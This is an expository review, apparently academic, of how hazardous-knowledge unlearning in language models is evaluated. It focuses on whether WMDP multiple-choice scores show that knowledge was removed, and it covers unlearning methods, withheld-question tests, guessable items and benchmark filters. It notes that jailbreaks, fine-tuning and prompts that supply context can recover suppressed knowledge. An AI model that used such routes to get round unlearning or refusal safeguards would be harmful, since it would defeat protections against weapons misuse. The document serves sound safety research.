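# Validity of proxy measurements in hazardous-knowledge unlearning evaluations

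## How hazardous-knowledge unlearning is evaluated, and what the score must show

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge while it keeps the rest. Computer scientists first studied it for privacy, because a company asked to delete someone's records has to decide what to do about the models it trained on those records. Unlearning now has a second use in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models are trained to predict text drawn from much of the internet, so they acquire a fair amount of knowledge about pathogens, software exploits and toxic chemicals. Some developers would like to remove the dangerous part of that knowledge before the public gets access.

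Unlearning is applied to a base model and produces an unlearned model. It is hard to test whether unlearning worked, because nobody can publish an exam on the knowledge that matters most. Evaluators instead use proxies, which are questions, texts and scores that stand in for the hazardous details. The value of the evaluation depends on how well these proxies track the hazardous knowledge itself.

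### Why remove knowledge when a model can refuse

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for also unlearning hazardous knowledge. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and attackers keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around it. Developers can filter dangerous texts out of the training data, but a customer who can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own data) can put the information back. A company that unlearns after any fine-tuning, just before it serves the model, avoids both problems in principle, because an attacker who jailbreaks the model would get nothing useful.

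That argument covers models that stay on the company's own servers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is much weaker for models that anyone can download, because their own method did not stop further training from restoring the score on cybersecurity questions. They also accept that defenders need much of the same knowledge and suggest that vetted researchers could keep access to the base model.

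The evidence an unlearning evaluation needs depends on the developer's goal. Counting refusals is enough if the developer only wants the model to refuse. Showing that the knowledge is gone requires evidence about what the model contains, and developers usually have only its outputs to go on. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) classify a blocked output as suppression, which may leave the knowledge recoverable, and say that refusal alone does not establish removal.

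Privacy researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the deleted records, which *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks by Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), calls the gold standard. This comparison isn't available for hazardous knowledge in a large model. Retraining a model with billions of parameters is too expensive, as Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs*, and outsiders rarely have the training data. Even a developer who could retrain might not know what to leave out, because, as Xu and colleagues note, a fact or capability may derive from records nobody can identify. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, by Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), instead states the goal in words: the model should no longer memorise the content chosen for removal and should preserve everything else. Evaluators use test questions to try to measure whether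 a model meets that goal.

### The objective and three families of method

Most methods adjust the model's parameters to make one sum as small as possible. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write it as

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters. D_f is the forget corpus, the texts a method trains on to remove knowledge, and D_r is the retain set, the texts it trains on to preserve other knowledge. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget corpus, in whatever sense the method defines. The retain loss ℓ_r rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. The model hardly changes when λ is very large, and nothing protects its other abilities when λ is zero. A single named method can therefore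 produce a range of models, and a published score applies to only one choice of settings.

Across many papers, "forget set" has two different meanings. Fan and colleagues use it for training texts (the forget corpus), while Thaker and colleagues use it for test questions that a successfully unlearned model should answer badly (the forget questions). This distinction matters a great deal for what a score can show.

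The oldest family of methods lowers the probability of forget text. Ordinary training makes each text in the corpus more probable, and gradient ascent simply runs that step in reverse. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always go lower, and it often ends in collapse: the model loses the ability to write coherent text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Its loss compares the probability that the current model gives to a forget text, π_θ, with the probability the base model gave it, π_ref:

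$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant the developer picks. If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, differentiating the loss shows that NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods agree. If β = 0.1 and each token (word fragment) in a 500-token passage has become about a tenth less probable, the multiplier for that passage drops to roughly 0.01, so NPO takes only a very small step on it. Lizzo and Heck report that this makes collapse markedly slower, though it does not rule collapse out.

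A second family leaves the output probabilities alone and scrambles the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, is the standard example:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2$$

M_θ(x) is the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads a forget text x, u is a random vector, and c sets its length. The retain loss is the squared distance between the activations of the unlearned model and the base model on the retain set. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, Li and colleagues applied this at the seventh layer with c = 6.5 and a retain weight of 1,200. Their first version, called CUT, steered activations in a supposedly meaningful direction, the difference between prompts that addressed the model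 as a novice and as an expert. Further experiments showed that the direction did not matter. The effect came from making the activations large, and a random vector worked just as well, so they simplified the method and renamed it.

Methods in the third family train the model to refuse. The I Don't Know (IDK) method uses the ordinary training loss, −log π_θ(y|x), as its forget loss, where x is a question on the forget topic and y is a refusal. Because this requires questions, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite their forget corpus as question-and-answer pairs. A similar method uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer a refusal over the true answer.

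The NPO loss acts on the probability of particular passages, the RMU loss on activations at one layer, and the IDK loss on the model's responses to questions. None of them includes a term for whether the model knows a fact. Developers hope that training on these losses also removes the knowledge, but they can only find out by testing the model.

### The standard test

The usual test of hazardous-knowledge unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions as publishable substitutes for more sensitive details. The set has 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Older citations give different figures because the first version of the WMDP paper counted 4,157 questions and reported results for an unlearning method called CUT.

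A harmless question in the same format would be "Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?", with the options (A) nucleus, (B) chloroplast, (C) ribosome and (D) cell wall. The evaluation software gives the model a line naming the subject, then the question, the options and the word "Answer:". It takes whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as the next token to be the model's choice. In this method, called letter scoring, the model never writes a sentence. Uniform guessing would get 25% right, which is the chance level.

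Evaluators also use retain questions, which the model should answer as well as it did before unlearning. These nearly always come from MMLU, a general exam that covers 57 subjects in the same four-option format as WMDP. Unlearning is considered successful if WMDP accuracy falls toward 25% while MMLU accuracy holds steady.

Thaker and colleagues reprint Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B. The table shows accuracy in percent. For comparison, it includes selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters most important to the forget corpus.

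| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |

RMU reduced the model's correct answers in biology from about 811 to about 397, where random guessing would give about 318. The drop is 84% of the difference between the original score and chance, and the figure for cybersecurity is similar. The model's MMLU score fell by only one point. SSD lowered the hazardous biology score by 13.5 points but the MMLU score by 17.4, so the MMLU score is needed to show whether a method also removes general knowledge.

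Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the safety gain would justify the damage to general ability. The RMU model's chemistry score did not change, so the model can still answer technical and somewhat alarming multiple-choice questions. A general failure at multiple choice therefore cannot explain the fall in its biology score.

Any accuracy carries some luck from the particular questions in the set. For an accuracy p on n questions the standard error is

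$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For RMU on biology, p is 0.312 and n is 1,273, which gives a standard error of 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The range within two standard errors of the score is about 28.6% to 33.8%. The drop from 63.7% is far too large to be noise. So is the remaining gap to 25%, at nearly five standard errors, so it is fair to describe the model's score as "near chance" but not "at chance".

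Much unlearning research relies on tests like this one. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, taken from a public reading list, and found that 82% evaluated with separate forget and retain questions. WMDP and TOFU together accounted for 31% of the papers. In TOFU, a model learns facts about fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. Thaker and colleagues concede that a reading list reflects its curators, but later evidence also suggests that the field relies heavily on a few benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 benchmarks in their survey, yet *K-Bench* (2026) names three that dominate the field: TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a set of news articles and novels.

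*Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) still report WMDP and MMLU accuracy for Zephyr-7B. Evaluations rarely test written answers. Fan and colleagues tabulated how the developers of twelve methods had tested them. For the seven methods tested on WMDP, the developers measured forgetting only by multiple-choice accuracy. Li and colleagues had warned that benchmarking only on WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues quote this warning and cite four papers that benchmarked only on WMDP.

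### From a lower score to missing knowledge

The RMU row in the table shows only that accuracy fell on one set of questions and held steady on another. A developer reading it wants to conclude that the model no longer has the dangerous knowledge and is otherwise as useful as before. That conclusion rests on five assumptions: the questions represent the hazard, the forget corpus matches the questions, the answer format measures knowledge, a low score means the knowledge is absent, and stable MMLU accuracy means the model is still as useful. An evaluation is valid to the extent that these assumptions hold. Using ten times as many biology questions would make the score more precise, cutting the standard error to 0.4 points, but would not strengthen any of these assumptions.

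The published questions are a valid proxy for hazardous knowledge if a model that fails them would also fail on the unpublished details. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The first claim is reasonable for a model that never learned the field, since someone ignorant of basic virology will not know advanced virology. It is less obvious for a model that learned both and then went through an unlearning procedure aimed at texts close to the published questions, because such a model could in principle lose the easier material and keep some of the harder.

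The second link, from forget corpus to question, concerns how close those texts are to the questions. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions because they wanted methods that generalise from limited samples. But the biology forget corpus consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and includes the papers from which the experts drew the questions. A fall in accuracy may therefore mean that the model has lost the subject or only what those particular papers cover, and the score alone cannot be used to tell which.

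Letter scoring uses the probabilities of the four answer letters after the word "Answer:", whereas a person seeking help would ask for an explanation. The inference from a low score therefore holds only if a model that cannot pick the right letter also cannot explain the content. Fan and colleagues call a fall in multiple-choice accuracy necessary but not sufficient, because a wrong letter is compatible with selective removal of the knowledge, a mere reshuffling of the four options, or a wider breakdown in the model's ability to write.

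Inferring ignorance from a low score also requires further evidence, because a model can fail a test for reasons other than not knowing. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option from the model's activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the answer is easy to read from the activations even though the model doesn't give it. The evidence is limited, since a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum of activations can express. The score might also overstate how much hazardous knowledge remains. A model that never read a hazardous text might still score above 25% by ruling out implausible options, in which case some of the 31.2% is not leftover hazardous knowledge.

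Xu and colleagues formalize the general requirement for a claim of removal. The target's remaining influence must stay under a set limit, retained ability must stay above a floor, and damage to other knowledge must stay under its own limit. These conditions must hold for every route to the knowledge, every kind of access and every point in time that the claim covers, with thresholds fixed in advance. Where a test is missing, the claim is unsupported. By that standard, a WMDP score covers one route (choosing among four answer letters), one kind of access (a plain prompt) and one moment (straight after unlearning). *K-Bench* similarly criticizes all three dominant benchmarks for measuring the model through a single output channel.

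The last link is from stable MMLU to preserved usefulness. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, so it can stay nearly the same while scores in a few subjects fall sharply. Under RMU, the overall score fell by one point while the virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. A hospital that wanted an assistant for its infectious-disease ward would consider that serious damage, while a developer worried about engineered pathogens might consider some of it an intended effect. The MMLU average cannot settle which of them is right.

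## Choosing publishable questions to stand in for withheld details

Evaluators cannot publish questions about the most dangerous details, so they ask about related material and assume that a model that fails those questions would also fail questions about the withheld details. WMDP is the standard attempt to choose such questions, and its designers tested the assumption directly once, in biology.

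### How experts built WMDP

Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the questions. Academics and technical consultants started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

The biology threat model runs from the idea for an attack, through repeated design, building and testing of an agent, to its release. Six topics cover these stages, including the history of bioweapons and the viral vectors that gene therapy also uses. The coverage is uneven, partly on purpose. The writers considered the release of a pandemic pathogen too sensitive to cover beyond what the historical questions contain. In cybersecurity, they concentrated on finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which account for about 1,240 of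 the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Only 20 concern reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target.

Li and colleagues place knowledge on three levels. At the bottom is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. At the top are the hazards themselves. WMDP asks about the level in between, and the writers looked there for three kinds of link to the hazard:

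- A precursor is something a person would have to know before reaching the hazard. Research on enhancing existing pathogens comes before the development of new ones, for example, and the writers expected that a model which unlearned the enhancement research would lose much of the rest as well.
- A neighbour belongs to the same topic as a sensitive question but falls on the publishable side of the line. This was the approach in chemistry, where a single topic can contain both textbook facts and facts nobody should print.
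- A component is one part of something that is dangerous once assembled. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread. The writers chose parts with mainly offensive uses, so that unlearning them would cost defenders less.

Experts then used their own judgment of the risks to flag sensitive questions, which the team dropped immediately. Two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export-control rules.

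This filtering made the set safe to publish but weakened it as a proxy. Reviewers were more likely to remove a draft question the more closely it resembled the hazard, so the published questions are safer on average than the full set the experts wrote. In biology, reviewers removed 122 questions as sensitive, about 9% of the 1,395 published and withheld questions combined.

### The test on 122 withheld questions

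Li and colleagues hold that a low score suggests missing knowledge, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. To support the first claim, they say they have shown empirically that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use. Their evidence is a single experiment with the 122 biology questions they had removed.

Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on the withheld questions before and after RMU, with the same four options and letter scoring as for the public ones. Both times the model did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, where its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. On the website of the Center for AI Safety, which led the project, they went further and wrote that unlearning the public information "successfully removes model knowledge" on the private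 questions too.

The experiment rules out the worst case for the proxy, in which RMU affects only the particular facts in the public questions. In that case, the withheld score would have stayed near 60%, and 122 questions are more than enough to detect that.

The comparison is much less informative about smaller differences. With 122 questions, the standard error near chance is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the full public biology set. Comparing a withheld score with a public score of 31.2% gives a combined standard error of about 4.4 points, so a real gap of almost 9 points, more than a quarter of the whole fall, could go undetected. The unlearned model could therefore have kept considerably more of the withheld knowledge than of the public knowledge without a detectable difference in scores.

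Li and colleagues also describe the result as a correlation between the two sets of questions. But they tested one model in two states, which gives only two data points, and two points always lie on a line. Showing a correlation would require testing a range of models and several unlearning methods.

The bigger problem is how similar the two sets are. The same project drafted the withheld questions, also as proxies, for the same benchmark, on the same topics and in the same format. The main known difference is that a reviewer flagged them. The base model, a small open model from 2023, did about as well on them as on the published questions. The details developers fear most are presumably rarer in training data than the material these questions cover.

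A method that damaged the model's knowledge of the whole domain, or its ability to answer multiple-choice questions about that domain, would also produce this result. The unchanged chemistry score rules out a general failure at multiple choice, but not a failure confined to text that looks like virology. RMU also lowered the model's score on harmless virology questions to about chance. A model that breaks down on anything resembling virology will fail the withheld questions whether or not the public ones were well chosen. The experiment included no benign questions of equal difficulty, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

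The experiment also covered only biology, so it did not test whether WMDP's public cybersecurity questions, which make up more than half of the benchmark, are a good proxy.

### From forgotten precursors to forgotten details

There is little direct evidence, so the case for proxy questions depends heavily on the argument that a model that has forgotten the precursor knowledge must also have forgotten the details. That inference is probably reasonable for a model that never read about the subject, because texts with advanced details tend to repeat the basics.

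An unlearned model has read about it, though, so what the evaluator needs to know is

$$P(\text{fails details} \mid \text{fails public questions, after unlearning})$$

whereas experience with ordinary models provides

$$P(\text{fails details} \mid \text{fails public questions, never learned}).$$

Unlearning can remove precursor knowledge but leave a detail intact, because the model may have learned the two independently. Rubisco, for example, is an enzyme that fixes carbon dioxide inside chloroplasts, but a base model may have learned what it does from thousands of sentences that never mention chloroplasts. Training that scrambles the model's handling of texts about chloroplasts may not affect what it knows about rubisco.

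Knowing a withheld fact doesn't depend on knowing its public neighbours, just as someone can know the boiling point of acetone without knowing that of ethanol. A public neighbour can therefore stand in for a withheld one only if unlearning spreads across the topic, as it appears to with RMU. But developers want methods that spread less, and Li and colleagues ask for more precise ones because RMU removed introductory virology along with the hazardous material. A method precise enough to spare the harmless neighbours of its forget corpus might also spare some hazardous ones. The proxy could therefore stop working as methods improve, so a developer using a new method can't simply cite the 122-question result.

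Components raise a different difficulty because the risk depends on how many of them a user needs from the model. Suppose unlearning leaves a 10% chance, independently for each of three components, that the model still knows it. The chance that it knows all three is 0.1%, which is reassuring if the user is a novice who needs all of them. The chance that it knows at least one is 27%. For a user who already has two and needs only the third, the chance that the model knows it is 10%, a hundred times the novice's chance of getting all three.

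Users can also supply the missing background themselves. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models did poorly on tests of this knowledge but could still use the information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. So the claim that a low-scoring model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse holds best when the user supplies none of it, even if the model never learned it in training.

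The questions cover a broad field, but a hazard may depend on only a few facts. If a model kept just those facts, its overall accuracy would not reveal it. For example, WMDP-Cyber has 20 questions on reconnaissance, though this is hardly the most worrying stage of an attack. A model that answered all 20 correctly and guessed on the other 1,967 would average 25.8%, which is within one standard error (about one point) of the 25% expected from guessing alone. Reporting each topic separately helps a little, but with 20 questions the standard error near chance is almost 10 points.

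### What developers read into a high score

Developers also use WMDP on models that have not undergone unlearning, and their published safety reports, often called system cards, are relevant to the claim about high scores. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI reports 87% on WMDP-Bio and, much like Li and colleagues, explains that a high score on its tests of dual-use knowledge means "greater capability to enable weapons development, not necessarily increased risk".

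Later reports show that a high WMDP score alone settles little about a model's risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 91%, against a human baseline of 61%, and the company added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge in response to this and related results. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 90.9%, and the company calls the model's dual-use knowledge "solid but sub-threshold". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.0% and again places the model below the safety thresholds. Nearly the same score has thus accompanied both new safeguards and a finding of limited uplift. xAI considers several tests together, and WMDP can't have been the deciding one. Scores have also stayed around 90% for several releases, which leaves little room to measure further gains. Epoch AI's review *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* covers WMDP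 and rates the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of expert-level problems about laboratory work, as substantially more informative.

xAI describes the WMDP questions as probing "operationally sensitive" knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues call the knowledge in WMDP-Bio related to biological threats "yet harmless", which fits better with how the experts built the set, since they removed whatever they judged sensitive. The label matters for unlearning: a reader who thinks the public questions are the sensitive knowledge will see no gap between failing them and lacking it.

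Grok 4.6 got 67.4% on the VCT and 47.8% on an internal companion test in biosecurity, which resembles a comparison of public with private questions. But xAI scores the internal test on a mixture of questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse, so the gap may reflect the scoring as much as the model's knowledge. These are tests of troubleshooting, and none of the four reports compares a model before and after unlearning. The reports support the claim about high scores but provide no evidence for or against the claim about low scores, which unlearning depends on.

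### A sharper test

A better experiment would keep the withheld questions but vary how far they are from the public ones. Before testing any model, experts would sort the withheld questions into bands. The nearest band could draw on the same source papers as the public questions, a middle band on other papers about the same topics, and the farthest on details that presuppose the public material but appear nowhere near it in print. Each band would have benign control questions in the same format that the base model answers correctly about as often. The match in difficulty matters because accuracy on a group of questions that starts at 35% can fall only 10 points before it reaches chance. Some controls should cover nearby subjects, such as harmless questions about plant viruses, because those would reveal general damage to the model's knowledge of virology.

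For band k, let H be the accuracy on the withheld questions and C the accuracy on the controls. The quantity of interest is the extra fall on the withheld questions:

$$D_k = (H_k^{\text{base}} - H_k^{\text{unlearned}}) - (C_k^{\text{base}} - C_k^{\text{unlearned}})$$

The figures below are invented, to show how different explanations would look. Falls are in percentage points.

| Fall on withheld questions (near, middle, far) | Fall on nearby controls | Most likely explanation |
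|---|---|---|
| 32, 31, 29 | 3, 2, 3 | The model lost the hazardous material selectively, details included |
| 32, 18, 4 | 3, 2, 3 | The model lost what the public questions cover and kept the distant details |
| 32, 31, 29 | 31, 30, 28 | The method damaged the whole domain, or answering within it |

The test on 122 questions corresponds to the first number in the first column, which is identical in all three rows.

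Such a test would need more questions than Li and colleagues had. With 122 withheld questions and 122 controls in a band, the standard error of D is around 8.7 points if the four accuracies are treated as independent. With 500 of each, it drops to about 4.3 points, and asking the same questions before and after unlearning should reduce it somewhat further. Three bands of that size would require 3,000 questions. WMDP cost at least $55 a question, so 3,000 would cost at least roughly $165,000. Finding experts who can write the questions in the farthest band would likely be harder than raising the money.

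The test should also cover several unlearning methods, including a blunt one and a precise one, because the public questions could be a good proxy for one but not the other. A model that never learned the material would be a useful comparison. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models and suggest using them as a test bed for unlearning research.

Researchers could rehearse the whole design on harmless subjects, where they can publish everything. Li and colleagues supply forget corpora for economics, law and physics, taken from openly licensed textbooks, along with the matching MMLU questions. Their physics run lowered scores in both high-school and college physics. That doesn't show that forgetting the basics also removes advanced knowledge, because the textbooks ranged from high-school to graduate level and the method trained on all of them. Restricting the corpus to high-school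 books and then testing on college physics would directly test the precursor argument. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, a method paper from November 2026, evaluates on all three subjects, but for hazardous knowledge it still relies on the public questions and treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting.

### Who could check a private test

Outsiders can check a proxy only if its questions are public. Li and colleagues created WMDP partly because existing evaluations were private, which kept most researchers from studying or improving on them. Anyone can rerun WMDP, compare methods on it and look for bad questions. Critics had to read the questions to object that some are guessable or harmless. With a private set, readers must trust both the score and the quality of questions they cannot see.

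This is a good reason to keep using a public set, particularly for comparing methods, but it doesn't show whether failure on that set carries over to the withheld details. Some outsiders have more access than others. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation some of whose staff helped create WMDP, had access to a developer's pre-release model from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter switched off, and ran its own tests of expert-level biology. A developer could make the same arrangement for unlearning by giving an outside group both the base model and the unlearned model. The group would publish the accuracy for each band and its controls, and keep the questions private. Other researchers still couldn't rerun the test, but a second group with its own withheld questions could check whether it gets the same pattern.

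## Checking whether the questions need hazardous knowledge

The WMDP questions are public, so an evaluator can check them for two faults before testing an unlearned model. A model may be able to guess some answers without the knowledge the experts wanted to test, and some questions may cover things that aren't dangerous. Either fault raises the ignorance floor, which is the accuracy a model without the hazardous knowledge would reach on the set. An evaluator who assumes this floor is 25% may misread the result.

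### Answers a model can guess

Guessing is easiest to see in TOFU, because a model can't have learned facts about its fictitious authors before being trained on them. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, gave TOFU multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that had not been trained on facts about these authors. It answered well over 63% correctly, compared with the 17% expected from uniform guessing among six options. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background. Only one option mentions Chile's history and culture, while the others mention Japanese gardens, Russian folklore and similar themes.

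Models know some real biology, so evaluators need another way to detect guessing on questions about it. The options-only test deletes the question and asks the model to choose from the four options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this test with four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The researchers found no evidence that memorised test questions alone explained this.

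O'Brien and colleagues ran the test on all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions with three open models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP's release, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain its score. All three models were right on the same 405 questions (31.81%). If their successes had been independent, that number would have been about 179, so the models probably used the same cues or knowledge.

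Length is one such cue. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) report in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that the longest option is correct in 42% of questions. Both groups used the same 1,273 questions, so sampling error can't explain the difference of about 50 questions. Where they give these figures, neither group says whether it measured length in characters or tokens, or how it treated ties. Either choice could explain the difference.

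Farrell and colleagues also found that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. Gemma 2B, the small model they tested, tended to choose "All of the above" whatever the other options were, even when the researchers moved it to the top of the list, where it makes no sense.

The options-only test misses answers that the question gives away. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) includes a harmless example from WMDP-Cyber, which asks what the "max_len" setting does in a software-testing tool. The correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Someone who has never heard of the tool could get this right, but only after reading the question.

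### When a correct guess still takes knowledge

A model can also pass the options-only test by using knowledge of the subject. Suppose the four options are "the nucleus digests food", "the chloroplast captures light energy", "the ribosome stores fat" and "the cell wall copies DNA". A biologist could pick the right answer without seeing the question, because only one of these statements is true. Strong models also have much of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models scored between 78% and 86% on the full questions. A filter that drops every question such models can answer from the options alone will therefore also drop some that they answer using subject knowledge.

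O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that this happened. They compared an unfiltered model with one they had trained using the stricter of two filters.

| Training data | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strictly filtered | 49.14% | 34.68% |

Removing texts about pathogens lowered accuracy by 24 points on the 405 questions that the options-only filter discards, and by 8.5 points on the other 868. That is about 98 and 74 fewer correct answers respectively, so more than half of the measured effect came from the discarded questions. The removal should have made little difference to those questions if they tested only the ability to spot a long or oddly phrased option. Some of the fall may reflect weaker guessing, since O'Brien and colleagues suspect that familiarity with biology helps a model exploit cues in the options. Even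 so, it would be wrong to treat all 405 questions as worthless.

An evaluator can sort the guessable questions further. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) has three models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question, which a judge model compares with the real one. It counts the item as flawed only if the models find the right answer but not the right question. In the paper's example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge. The best judge model agreed with human labels 82% of the time, so a person should still read the borderline cases.

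A model that can guess an answer from the choices alone doesn't necessarily do so when it can also read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested twelve models on 820 commonsense questions and found no sign that they relied on such shortcuts when given the full question. This is more reassuring for base models than for unlearned models, which may have only the shortcut left.

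### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to run the options-only test with several models and drop every question that all of them get right. O'Brien and colleagues did this and kept 868 questions. Their unfiltered model scored 52.79% on the full set and 43.20% on this subset. Its margin above chance therefore fell from 28 points to 18, which leaves less room to measure forgetting.

The filter also catches only the cues that the chosen models use. If the 405 removed questions are subtracted from each model's total of correct answers, the three models score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining 868 without seeing the question. These scores make the filter look more effective than it is, because it removed exactly the questions that all three models answered correctly. A different model might score higher. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*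 (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Earlier researchers had cut HellaSwag down to a subset on which prompted models guessed less well. Chandak and colleagues then trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, and it scored 93% on the subset and 87% on the original.

Another fix, called cloze scoring, is to hide the options and compare how probable the model finds each answer's text. It works only for questions that make sense without their options, which rules out questions like "Which of these fruits contains the most vitamin C?" and any with "All of the above" as an answer. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify unsuitable questions, dropping 197 and keeping 1,076. They lost few questions, and the tested model could no longer compare the options. But a question like the one about "max_len"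 can still make its own answer look probable. Cloze results also aren't comparable with ordinary WMDP scores.

Farrell and colleagues wanted to test unlearning only on facts the base model knew. They asked each question with its four answer options in all 24 possible orders and kept it only if the model was right every time. Gemma 2B answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly in the standard order, but only 172 correctly in every order.

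This filter removes correct answers that come from lucky guesses or a preference for a particular letter. It doesn't remove those that come from picking the longest option, which stays the longest in every order. When Farrell and colleagues deleted the question text and left only the answer options, the model still got 39 of the 172 questions right in all 24 orders.

The filter is also very strict. If the model had known some answers and guessed uniformly on the rest, 560 correct answers would imply that it knew roughly 322, nearly twice as many as survived the filter. The discarded questions probably cover many facts that the model knows less firmly but that could still help an attacker. Each base model also gets its own set of questions, which makes it hard to compare results across models.

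Another option is to keep only questions with short answers. The CIR paper starts from a version of WMDP that excludes duplicates and questions that test skills, then keeps questions with answers under 60 characters and drops those with "all of the above" or "none of the above". That leaves 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions, about 15% of each original set. The filter was meant to separate the hazardous fact from harmless surrounding words. It doesn't fully remove answer length as a cue, since the longest option was correct in 12 of a sample of 28 cybersecurity questions from these experiments. *RepSelect* (2026) uses the same questions but holds out only half for testing, which leaves 95 biology questions and a standard error of 4.4 percentage points near chance.

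| Biology questions kept | Number | Standard error near chance | Cues that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 1.2 points | All kinds |
| Not guessed by all three models | 868 | 1.5 points | Question wording, cues other models use |
| Answerable with options hidden | 1,076 | 1.3 points | Question wording |
| Right in all 24 orders (Gemma 2B) | 172 | 3.3 points | Length, question wording |
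| Short answers only | 189 | 3.1 points | Some length, question wording |

Developers could instead rewrite the wrong options, but this can create new faults. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues looked at MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU for which a language model wrote extra options meant to be wrong. Models' accuracy fell as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and others were correct.

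It seems best to report scores on both the full set and the 868-question subset. If a method lowers both scores, a loss of guessing ability is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If it lowers only the full score, the evaluator should look at the 405 guessable questions individually before deciding what the model has lost.

### Questions that test nothing dangerous

None of these filters checks whether a question is hazardous. Easley and Farquhar had a person rate 128 questions from WMDP-Cyber, and 20 of them tested harmless knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks what people use to compress files. Everyone who administers a computer needs these basics, even though attackers need them too, and Li and colleagues wanted models to keep general knowledge of this kind.

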